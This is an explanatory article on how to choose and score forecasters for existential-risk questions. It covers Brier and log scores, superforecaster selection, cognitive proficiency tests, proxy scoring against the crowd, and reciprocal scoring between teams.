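# Choosing forecasters for existential-risk questions: human, AI and hybrid teams compared

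## What makes a good forecaster, and why is existential risk a hard case?

Existential-risk forecasting estimates the probability of human extinction, or of disasters of comparable scale, usually by a date decades away. People who make policy about these dangers already rely on such forecasts, mostly without writing them down. For example, a legislature that holds hearings on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) has presumably decided that those risks are big enough to matter. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast that hardly anyone in these debates states the probability they start from (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

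An organisation that wants a probability for an existential risk could ask people with proven forecasting records, specialists in the subject, AI systems or some mixture. To choose sensibly among them, it needs a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. A good method exists for elections and ceasefires, but it works badly for extinction.

### Scoring a probability

It takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, the events she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on. But calibration is not enough. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also discriminates, which means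 she gives higher probabilities to the things that then happen than to the things that don't.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold until June. If it holds, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it collapses, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Some researchers double these figures. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), for example, uses a scale from 0 to 2 on which a 50% forecast scores 0.5, so scores from studies that use different scales can't be compared directly.

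Now suppose that she believes 80% but is tempted to say 95%, to look decisive. By her own lights, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The bolder one has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825, which is worse. This holds generally. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for error, which is zero only when p equals q. This makes the scoring rule strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports what she believes. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the penalty is also symmetric, so a guess two points too high receives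 exactly the same penalty as one two points too low.

Many natural-looking measures lack this property. An obvious example is the share of calls a forecaster gets right, counting anything above 50% as a "yes". This measure treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, and does the same with 0.4% and 3%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against it because it gives forecasters no incentive to report honest probabilities.

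Organisations usually combine many people's forecasts into an aggregate, such as the median or a weighted average. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two people say 60% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The choice of method matters more when the probabilities are tiny. If nine people put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and a tenth person puts it at 30%, the median is 0.1%, but the tenth person's forecast raises the mean to about 3%.

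### Superforecasters and domain experts

The best-known evidence that some people are consistently better at forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and had them forecast more than 100 questions in each season of about nine months. The questions were short-range and mostly about geopolitics and economics. At the end of a season, the project ranked people by accuracy and selected roughly the top 2%. With that many questions, a lucky guesser was much less likely to rank near the top than with only five. The people selected were the original "superforecasters", a term that now covers anyone whom organisers pick for top accuracy in a large tournament.

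Organisers can find domain experts by reading résumés, as Atanasov and Himmelstein put it, but skilled forecasters have to demonstrate their skill through scored forecasts. Whether expertise brings forecasting skill is an open empirical question. "Expert" is also a less precise label than "superforecaster". Karger called it "a very amorphous concept" when describing how his team had recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biological risk. Research assistants sorted some 500 applicants by background, and the final sample was made up of people willing to spend four months forecasting. Both labels describe how someone was selected, so a superforecaster may also know the subject well.

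### What counts as a catastrophe or an extinction

Karger's team was recruiting for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to human extinction and so could not be compared.

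They set two thresholds. A catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. An extinction event leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, so it need not be literal extinction. Both thresholds are very high. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. He also thinks nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction, since people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive at least the blasts.

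Other writers define existential catastrophe differently. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions still living. His book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most widely quoted personal estimates, but they and the tournament's estimates cover somewhat different outcomes.

### Outcomes that come too late

The Good Judgment Project could identify its superforecasters because its questions resolved within months. The same method can't be used for the question of whether humanity will survive to 2100. By the time that question resolves, the forecasters will be dead or very old, and the decisions their forecasts should have informed will have been made long before.

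*Long range subjective probability* scored judgments about nuclear proliferation and national borders that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of up to 25 years. That is about the longest the field has waited to score forecasts, and it is less than a third of the time from 2022 to 2100. The organisers of the 2022 tournament held money in escrow to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but they found no workable equivalent for the end of the century, since the promise of ten dollars in 2100 does not motivate anybody.

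The delay affects how people think as well as how organisers choose them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) cite earlier work of Tetlock's in which forecasters who expected no early feedback made stronger forecasts, driven more by their theories. This suggests that forecasters may scrutinise their own reasoning less when nobody can check the answer. An organiser can substitute questions that resolve soon, such as whether an AI system will pass some test by next year, but then has to argue that these are relevant to extinction.

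### No reward for being right

Waiting for the outcome would not be enough, because a forecaster who correctly predicts human extinction cannot collect a prize or benefit from a better reputation. Proper scoring rules therefore no longer give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs.

A Brier score rewards honest forecasts about a ceasefire, but on extinction it rewards a forecast of zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is 3%, and her prize shrinks as her Brier score rises. If humanity dies out, nobody pays her, so her score matters only if humanity survives. In that case her score is p², where p is the probability she reported, and it is lowest when p is zero. Track records have the same defect. Anyone who compares forecasters' records in 2100 will live in a world where humanity survived, so the person who said 0.4% will have a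 better score than the person who said 3%, and the person who said zero will have the best score of all. Catastrophe questions are less exposed to this problem because most of humanity could survive a catastrophe, and someone might still be around to pay the prize.

It is hard to say how far this lowers real forecasts. Alexander thought the objection weak because most of the tournament's money went on other things, including persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of intermediate events, and participants were mostly giving their honest impressions. He added that the possible gain from shading a forecast of 3% or 0.4% was too small to bother with. This seems a fair defence of the participants' honesty, but it also implies that incentives for accuracy, which had a real effect in the IARPA tournament, have almost no effect on these questions.

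### Scores that barely separate small probabilities

Alexander's two figures roughly match the probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100 that the median superforecaster and the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament. The gap between them matters enormously for policy but barely affects a forecaster's Brier score.

Suppose the true chance is 3%, so that the forecaster who says 3% is exactly right and the one who says 0.4% is too low by a factor of more than seven. A single question can go two ways:

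| Outcome | Chance | Score of the 0.4% forecast | Score of the 3% forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | 97% | 0.000016 | 0.000900 | −0.000884 |
| Event happens | 3% | 0.992016 | 0.940900 | +0.051116 |

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 0.4%. Under the Brier score, the worse forecaster does slightly better the 97% of the time that the event doesn't happen, and loses by a larger margin the 3% of the time that it does. On average she loses by (0.03 − 0.004)² = 0.000676 points per question. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0089, roughly thirteen times the average.

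Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0089/√n. The expected gap of 0.000676 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n is about 690. Around 21 of those 690 events would have to happen. Even then, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold by chance about half the time. In a season of 100 such questions, about as many as were needed to pick the original superforecasters, the person who says 0.4% would come out ahead roughly one time in five.

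Seismologists also have to score forecasts of rare events, but they can pool data from many regions and years. For human extinction we have only one case to observe, not 690 independent ones. Survival to 2100 would barely help us choose between the two forecasters, since it would shift the odds between them by a factor of 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

Ordinary tournaments do not show who can forecast existential risks well, because their scores come mostly from questions about more likely events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical set of 100 questions, half of them near coin-flips and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin-flips averages a score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events but moderate skill on the coin-flips averages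 about 0.1 and looks clearly better. According to Karger, most of what researchers know about how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. A superforecaster's title is thus good evidence of skill in that range, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting events with probabilities near zero.

One remedy is to switch to the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it depends on ratios between probabilities, whereas the Brier score depends on differences. *The problem with the Brier score* shows why this matters with the example of an event that has a one-in-ten chance. A forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of one in four, even though a forecast of zero treats a real possibility as impossible. Under the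 logarithmic score, someone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives a score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential-risk tournaments on these grounds. Repeating the calculation above with logarithmic scores reduces the number of questions needed from about 690 to about 400, which is still far more than anyone can get.

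The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that organisers judge every outcome correctly. If they wrongly marked one question in a hundred as having happened, they would add about seven false events to the 21 real ones, raising the apparent base rate by a third. The same error rate would matter much less for questions with roughly even odds.

It is also unclear whether people can give meaningful estimates of probabilities this small. Karger and colleagues note a long-known tendency to ignore a tiny chance until a question draws attention to it, and then to give it too much weight. During the podcast, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she moved to one in 70,000, close to the answer he had in mind of about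 one in 50,000. That one comparison raised her estimate at least fourteenfold, in this case towards the truth. Karger said nobody yet knows whether such prompts help on average. Guesses about stings and lightning can be checked against death records, but no such record exists for extinction.

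## How are talented forecasters identified?

Nobody can rank forecasters by their record on human extinction, so organisers have to use other evidence. The best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy is their past accuracy on other questions. Their forecasting habits and their scores on some short reasoning tests also help predict it. Their qualifications and their own opinion of their expertise barely help, at least in the tournaments researchers have studied.

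### Track records and luck

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer and when, so ranking them fairly at the end of a season took some care. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that a forecast counted every day until the volunteer replaced it. Volunteers who came late to a question received their peers' median score for the days they had missed. Those who skipped a question received the median score for all of it, so they couldn't climb the leaderboard just by avoiding hard questions.

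Even in a fair ranking, the people at the top are usually both more skilled and luckier than average, and only the skill carries over to the next season. Their scores therefore tend to fall back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The fall is larger when the correlation between one season's scores and the next is lower. A correlation of 0 means the old scores don't help predict the new ones, and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

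Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between one season's scores and the next is 0.45. People in the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Next season we should expect them to average only 0.45 × 2.4, or about 1.1 standard deviations above it. That is roughly the 86th percentile, which is good but well below the top 2%.

A realistic correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next is 0.45. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that leaderboard ranks in the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. Ranks in the project's prediction markets, where traders competed on earnings, correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a higher year-to-year correlation of 0.65.

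Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, instead of regressing to the mean. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, much more than selection alone would produce. If scores followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again.

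Unless superforecaster status was easier to keep than to earn, something besides their original skill must have kept superforecasters performing well. The obvious candidate is the elite teams the project then put them in, where they could share information and argue. Teams in the tournament were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and listed ability, motivation and a richer working environment among the causes. An organisation that hires one superforecaster to work alone should therefore expect her to be somewhat less accurate than her record suggests.

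Short records are much less useful. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two small COVID-19 tournaments for public health practitioners in England, with 17 participants in the first and nine of the same people in the second. There was minimal correlation between people's performance in the two tournaments, but with only nine people, a real difference in skill could easily have gone undetected.

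A forecaster's track record also becomes less predictive over time. When Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves of about 21 questions, the scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74, well above the correlation between seasons. This is presumably because the random halves cover the same months, when a forecaster has the same free time and interest in the news, whereas between seasons people have children, change jobs or get bored, which affects their accuracy.

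### Allowing for hard questions

A forecaster's raw Brier score depends on which questions she answered. The usual correction is to standardise her score on each question by subtracting her peers' average score and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.09 on an easy question where her peers average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Another scores 0.30 on a hard question where the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The first has the better (lower) raw score, but her standardised score is +1, which is worse than average, while the other's is −1, which is better than average.

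Standardising treats every question as equally good evidence of skill. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, drops that assumption. It estimates each person's ability and each question's properties at the same time. In a common version for right-or-wrong answers, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

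Here b is the question's difficulty, so a person whose ability equals b has an even chance of getting it right. The parameter a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. If a = 1, an average person (θ = 0) and someone one standard deviation better (θ = 1) get a very easy question (b = −3) right 95% and 98% of the time, so a right answer hardly helps to tell them apart. On a question with b = 0.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, so a right answer is much better evidence of ability.

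Forecasts need a more elaborate model because they are probabilities and because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) presents a model that predicts the accuracy of each forecast from the person's ability, the question's properties and the time left, and tests it on two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament. The first season had 326 reasonably active volunteers and 188 questions, and the second had 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 398 questions.

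The item response model identified skill better than simple standardised scores did. After 80 questions had resolved in the first season, a prediction combining the model's estimates with people's activity and background explained 57% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on later questions. With simple scores instead, it explained 34%. In the second season, after 200 questions, the figures were 53% and 41%.

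These gains mostly disappeared when the researchers used the skill estimates to weight forecasts when combining them. Weighting by any sensible measure of skill beat equal weighting, but the sophisticated measure beat the simple one only slightly in the first season and not significantly in the second. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that item response models work best when most people answer most of the questions, which rarely happens in open tournaments. An organiser who can only calculate standardised scores loses little by using them.

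### Clues other than accuracy

Resolved questions are often unavailable when an organiser has to choose. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 possible measures of skill and sorted them into five categories:

- *Accuracy-related* measures compare forecasts with outcomes.
- *Intersubjective* measures compare them with other people's forecasts.
- *Behavioural* measures record what people do on the forecasting platform, such as how often they change their minds.
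- *Dispositional* measures come from tests of intelligence, thinking style and personality.
- *Expertise-based* measures cover knowledge tests, qualifications and self-ratings.

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare, so the researchers also calculated many of these measures for the same 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, all of whom had worked alone. The table shows how well some of these measures predicted accuracy. For measures that come from the forecasts themselves, the correlation is with accuracy on the half of the questions that the researchers had held back. A positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

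| Category | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-related | Standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| Accuracy-related | Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Accuracy-related | Calibration | 0.36 |
| Intersubjective | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Behavioural | Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Behavioural | Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Behavioural | Answering many questions | −0.25 |
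| Dispositional | Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Dispositional | Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Dispositional | Conscientiousness questionnaire | −0.13 |
| Expertise-based | Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Expertise-based | Advanced degree | About 0 |
| Expertise-based | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation a measure accounts for. The intelligence tests therefore account for about 7% of the differences in accuracy, and closeness to the crowd accounts for 36%. Among the accuracy-related measures, discrimination correlates more strongly with accuracy than calibration does, because most of these forecasters were fairly well calibrated.

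Closeness to the crowd helps identify talented forecasters because the crowd's forecast is usually better than most individuals' forecasts. An organiser can also calculate this closeness before any question resolves. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the measures into a single regression that discards any measure adding too little. When no outcomes were available, closeness to the crowd on a person's first forecast received the largest weight. Confident first forecasts and frequent updates also helped identify talented forecasters. Intelligence added very little, and education, political knowledge and self-rated expertise dropped out.

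The behavioural results suggest that good forecasters follow the news and adjust their forecasts a little at a time. In work that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, people who mentioned comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) in their written explanations also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 in two studies. People who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate.

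Self-reports are much weaker evidence of forecasting talent. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, had better judgment than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But the questionnaire that separates the two did not significantly predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that well-known questionnaires also become less useful as people learn which answers look good. They advise organisers who want open-minded forecasters to count how often people update their forecasts.

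Tests taken in advance are most useful before forecasters have a track record. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, test scores and demographic details explained only 14% of the differences between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Himmelstein and colleagues found that once as few as 20 questions had resolved, past performance, including how active people had been, predicted later accuracy better than these measures did.

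Some of the weak results for expertise come from crude measures. An advanced degree can be in any subject, and a quiz on world politics is a poor test of whether someone understands a particular conflict. But more specific measures have not predicted accuracy much better. In studies of clinical trials, doctors who had worked on a trial predicted its results no better than outside observers did, and the correlation between accuracy and a researcher's citation record was 0.00 in one study and 0.15 in another. These findings are a good reason not to treat a CV as evidence of forecasting skill. However, most of the evidence comes from geopolitics and economics, so it doesn't show that knowledge of AI or virology is useless for questions about AI or pandemics.

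### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Running a nine-month tournament to find good forecasters is expensive. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and others, first posted in 2024) offers a one-hour alternative that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions.

Some of the tasks resemble parts of an ordinary intelligence test, such as completing a series of numbers or a pattern of shapes. Others are closer to forecasting. One tests for "denominator neglect", which is preferring 7 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 7 is bigger than 1. In another, people revise a probability as new evidence arrives. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at this kind of revision predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

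The forecasting questions are about quantities that change over time, so the organisers can reuse a question with a new date. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a 2025 talk about the test, explains that people give five rising estimates for each quantity. For a fuel price, the lowest would be a figure the price will very probably exceed, and the highest a figure it will very probably stay below. A strictly proper scoring rule penalises each estimate according to its distance from the outcome. The test takes an hour, but this part of the score is not available until the questions resolve, a month or more later.

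The current version of the paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, up from a little over 60% in an early version. The newer figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.74 correlation between two halves of a Good Judgment Project record. However, the two correlations come from different people answering different kinds of questions, so they don't show that an hour of testing predicts accuracy better than a track record does.

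The measured correlation between a trait and accuracy depends heavily on who is tested. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that if a tournament admitted only people with an IQ above 140, IQ would seem to have little to do with accuracy, because everyone's IQ would be similar. A milder version of this may have occurred in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where scores on a number-series test correlated with accuracy at 0.15 among the volunteers, who had sought out a geopolitical tournament, and at 0.30 among the Mechanical Turk workers.

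Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, examined how well cognitive tasks alone can identify good forecasters. They used two samples from the same project. In the first, 170 people recruited through Facebook each answered 15 forecasting questions. In the second, about eight months later, 1,194 people answered 36. Cognitive ability correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the first sample and 0.67 in the second, so it accounted for somewhat under half of the variance in accuracy in the larger sample.

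These correlations are more than twice the 0.27 found for intelligence tests in the Good Judgment Project. Two likely reasons are that the participants were more varied and that they all answered the same questions, which removes much of the noise that comes from letting people choose their own. The participants also forecast where a series of numbers was heading, a task fairly similar to some of the cognitive tests. Predicting whether a government will fall may depend less on the same abilities.

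The full set of cognitive tests took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues used item response theory to measure how much information each test provided per minute about people of different abilities. In the first sample, a 17-minute selection of tests correlated with accuracy at 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the full set. Adding two longer tests brought the time to 38 minutes and the correlation to 0.67.

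The researchers also simulated an adaptive version, in which everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. After each test, the program estimates the person's ability from her results so far and gives her the remaining test that should narrow that estimate fastest. When the researchers replayed the data of 146 people, the correlation between these estimates and accuracy passed 0.5 after the first test, on denominator neglect, and levelled off after around an hour of testing. Most people would have taken the tests in a similar order, so a fixed list would probably do nearly as well.

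### Better at screening out than at picking out

Most of the cognitive tests were more informative about people of below-average ability than about people near the top. This may be partly because strong candidates bunch together near the maximum score. The scoring method adds to the problem by treating anyone who beats the highest score in the original sample as having only equalled it.

Two-thirds of proven superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so an organiser who invited only the top quarter would turn away a third of them. The top 20% of test-takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of superforecasters. Among 1,000 applicants, the test would therefore identify about 200 people at roughly that level, whereas the Good Judgment Project's rule of selecting the top 2% would have picked 20. Superforecasting ability may be more common than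 the 2% rule implies, or the test's questions may not let the very best forecasters score much higher than other strong ones.

Either way, the test makes more sense as a filter than as a final selection. An organiser with thousands of applicants can use it to remove the weakest quickly, then let the rest build a track record on questions that resolve.

### What short-run questions leave unmeasured

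Researchers validated all these methods on questions that resolved soon. In the Good Judgment Project, the median question stayed open for 81 days. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition's questions lasted an average of 68 days in the first season and 87 in the second. Kokotajlo notes that such results offer no direct evidence about how predictable distant events are or whether the same methods work on them. He still thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general skills for finding the truth, because geopolitical questions vary widely and people who did well on some of them tended to do well on others.

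Some of the best signs of skill, however, would be hard to use on an existential-risk question. Frequent small updates are informative when relevant news arrives every week, but a few months of news should barely move a forecast about 2100. Of the principles that the Good Judgment Project taught, only the use of comparison classes significantly predicted more accurate forecasts, and sensitivity to base rates raises a person's score on the Forecasting Proficiency Test. Both skills are most useful when many similar past cases exist, so someone who is excellent at finding the right base rate for a coup might have no special talent for judging a danger that has never occurred.

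Atanasov and Himmelstein considered how to choose people for an existential-risk tournament with questions lasting from several months to a hundred years. They expected accuracy measures to add little early on and intersubjective measures to add the most, followed by behavioural ones. They rated intelligence and knowledge tests as moderately useful, and other signs of expertise as of little use. These ratings are informed guesses that extrapolate from short-run tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists even the link between short-run accuracy and accuracy over five to eight years as an open question, and the institute hopes to learn more as its 2030 questions resolve.

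## How can forecasters be scored on questions that will not resolve for decades?

When an outcome is decades away, organisers can score a forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts, or they can ask forecasters about earlier events that bear on the distant one. Both approaches produce scores quickly, but the other forecasts can be wrong and the earlier events can turn out to be irrelevant.

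### Scoring against the crowd

Proxy scoring uses the Brier score formula but replaces the outcome with the crowd's combined forecast. If p is a forecaster's probability and c is the crowd's, the score is (p − c)². Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* for questions such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030, since few forecasters would wait that long to be paid.

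A forecaster who is scored against the crowd's combined forecast, instead of the outcome, gets her best expected score by reporting what she expects that forecast to be. Witkowski and colleagues proved that this rule is strictly proper only if the crowd's forecast is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the condition in terms of what forecasters believe. Honest reporting gets them the best expected score if they all think the combined forecast is a better estimate than their own and expect the others to be honest.

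Witkowski and colleagues set c to the average forecast m, pushed away from 50% by the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²). The formula turns an average of 70% into 84%, and it worked well on geopolitical questions. It would also turn 3% into about 0.1%, so an organiser should not apply it to extinction questions without a good reason.

Proxy scoring removes the luck in a single outcome by comparing each forecast with the crowd's. If the true probability is 3%, Brier scores take about 690 resolved questions to separate a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 0.4%. Proxy scoring separates them after one question, but it ranks the worse forecaster first if the crowd's forecast is 0.4% rather than 3%.

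On ordinary questions, proxy scores track accuracy well. In the Good Judgment Project data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the correlation between proxy scores and accuracy was 0.69 when both came from the same questions and 0.60 when they did not. They also report an earlier test that compared pairs of forecasters, in which the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

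Those forecasters chose their own questions and timing, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, had everyone forecast the same events at the same times. In their main sample, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health five times, about three weeks apart. Proxy scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66 overall. Across all 462 ways of splitting the events into groups of five and six, proxy scores on one group correlated with accuracy on the other at 0.44 on average.

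*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, the researchers' talk on this experiment, reports that a single forecaster with a top proxy score was about as accurate as a much larger random group. The same person came first in every round, so the researchers checked that this was not a fluke by picking people at random from the top 50, and the advantage remained. Proxy scores helped mostly by filtering out people who made large errors, and were worse at telling good forecasters from very good ones.

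When there are few questions, comparing forecasters with the crowd may measure their skill better than comparing them with outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that crowd-based scores captured ability more efficiently in a study of 894 people, because a good crowd forecast is less noisy than one yes-or-no result.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

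Proxy scoring penalises forecasters who report that they disagree with the crowd. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking each forecaster for both her own probability and her prediction of the average answer others will give. They can check the prediction as soon as everyone has answered, and pay her for its accuracy. She then has no reason to misreport her own probability, but she also isn't paid to work hard on it.

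Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is also evidence of forecasting skill. In an experiment by Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (*Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*), 1,010 people made their own forecasts, then predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would forecast. Those who predicted others' forecasts better tended to make more accurate forecasts of their own.

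### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and paying each person for predicting the other team's median. Suppose each person starts with $100 and loses $10 for every squared percentage point between her forecast and that median:

| Team | Forecaster | Forecast | Other team's median | Squared gap | Payment |
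|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2% | 4% | 4 | $60 |
| 1 | Ben | 3% | 4% | 1 | $90 |
| 1 | Cara | 7% | 4% | 9 | $10 |
| 2 | Dev | 1% | 3% | 4 | $60 |
| 2 | Eve | 4% | 3% | 1 | $90 |
| 2 | Finn | 5% | 3% | 4 | $60 |

Cara would have earned $100 by saying 4%, but she could not see the other team's forecasts. If she expected its members to study the question carefully and find the evidence that had persuaded her, 7% was her best guess at their median too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they must coordinate without talking.

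Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable, because once two people have chosen it, the third loses by choosing another.

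Serious work becomes the only stable choice for forecasters if everyone knows that at least one person will always do it, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. The last condition is hard to meet for existential risk, where careful people disagree by large factors. Forecasters could easily match one another's answers by looking up a well-known published estimate, such as one from *The Precipice*, instead of doing the work.

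The researchers also give a more general model. A forecaster cares somewhat about the truth, with weight α, and is paid for closeness to the other forecasters' average, with weight π. Her best forecast is

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her guess at the others' average) / (α + π).

If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, a forecaster's own evidence is her best guide to both quantities, so she reports what it suggests. A larger prize also gives her more reason to gather better evidence.

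This reasoning can fail when a forecaster has private information. Because she is paid for matching the other team's median, she may ignore an untranslated article she has read if she thinks that team has missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, the median will reflect the article only if whoever finds it convinces about half the team.

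*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters before the outcome is known. People forecast one at a time, after seeing all earlier forecasts, and after each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing. The organisers pay people for moving the forecast closer to the final one, except for the last few, who get a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, and people who disagree about extinction often disagree about those priors. In experiments, related schemes have had mixed results.

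### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, for later that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Prizes for a control group were drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, scoring −0.61 against −0.51.

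This is good evidence that predicting skilled people's forecasts can motivate about as much care as predicting events. It is weaker evidence for questions about extinction, because the superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would soon resolve. On a question about 2100, each team would instead be trying to predict the other's forecasts.

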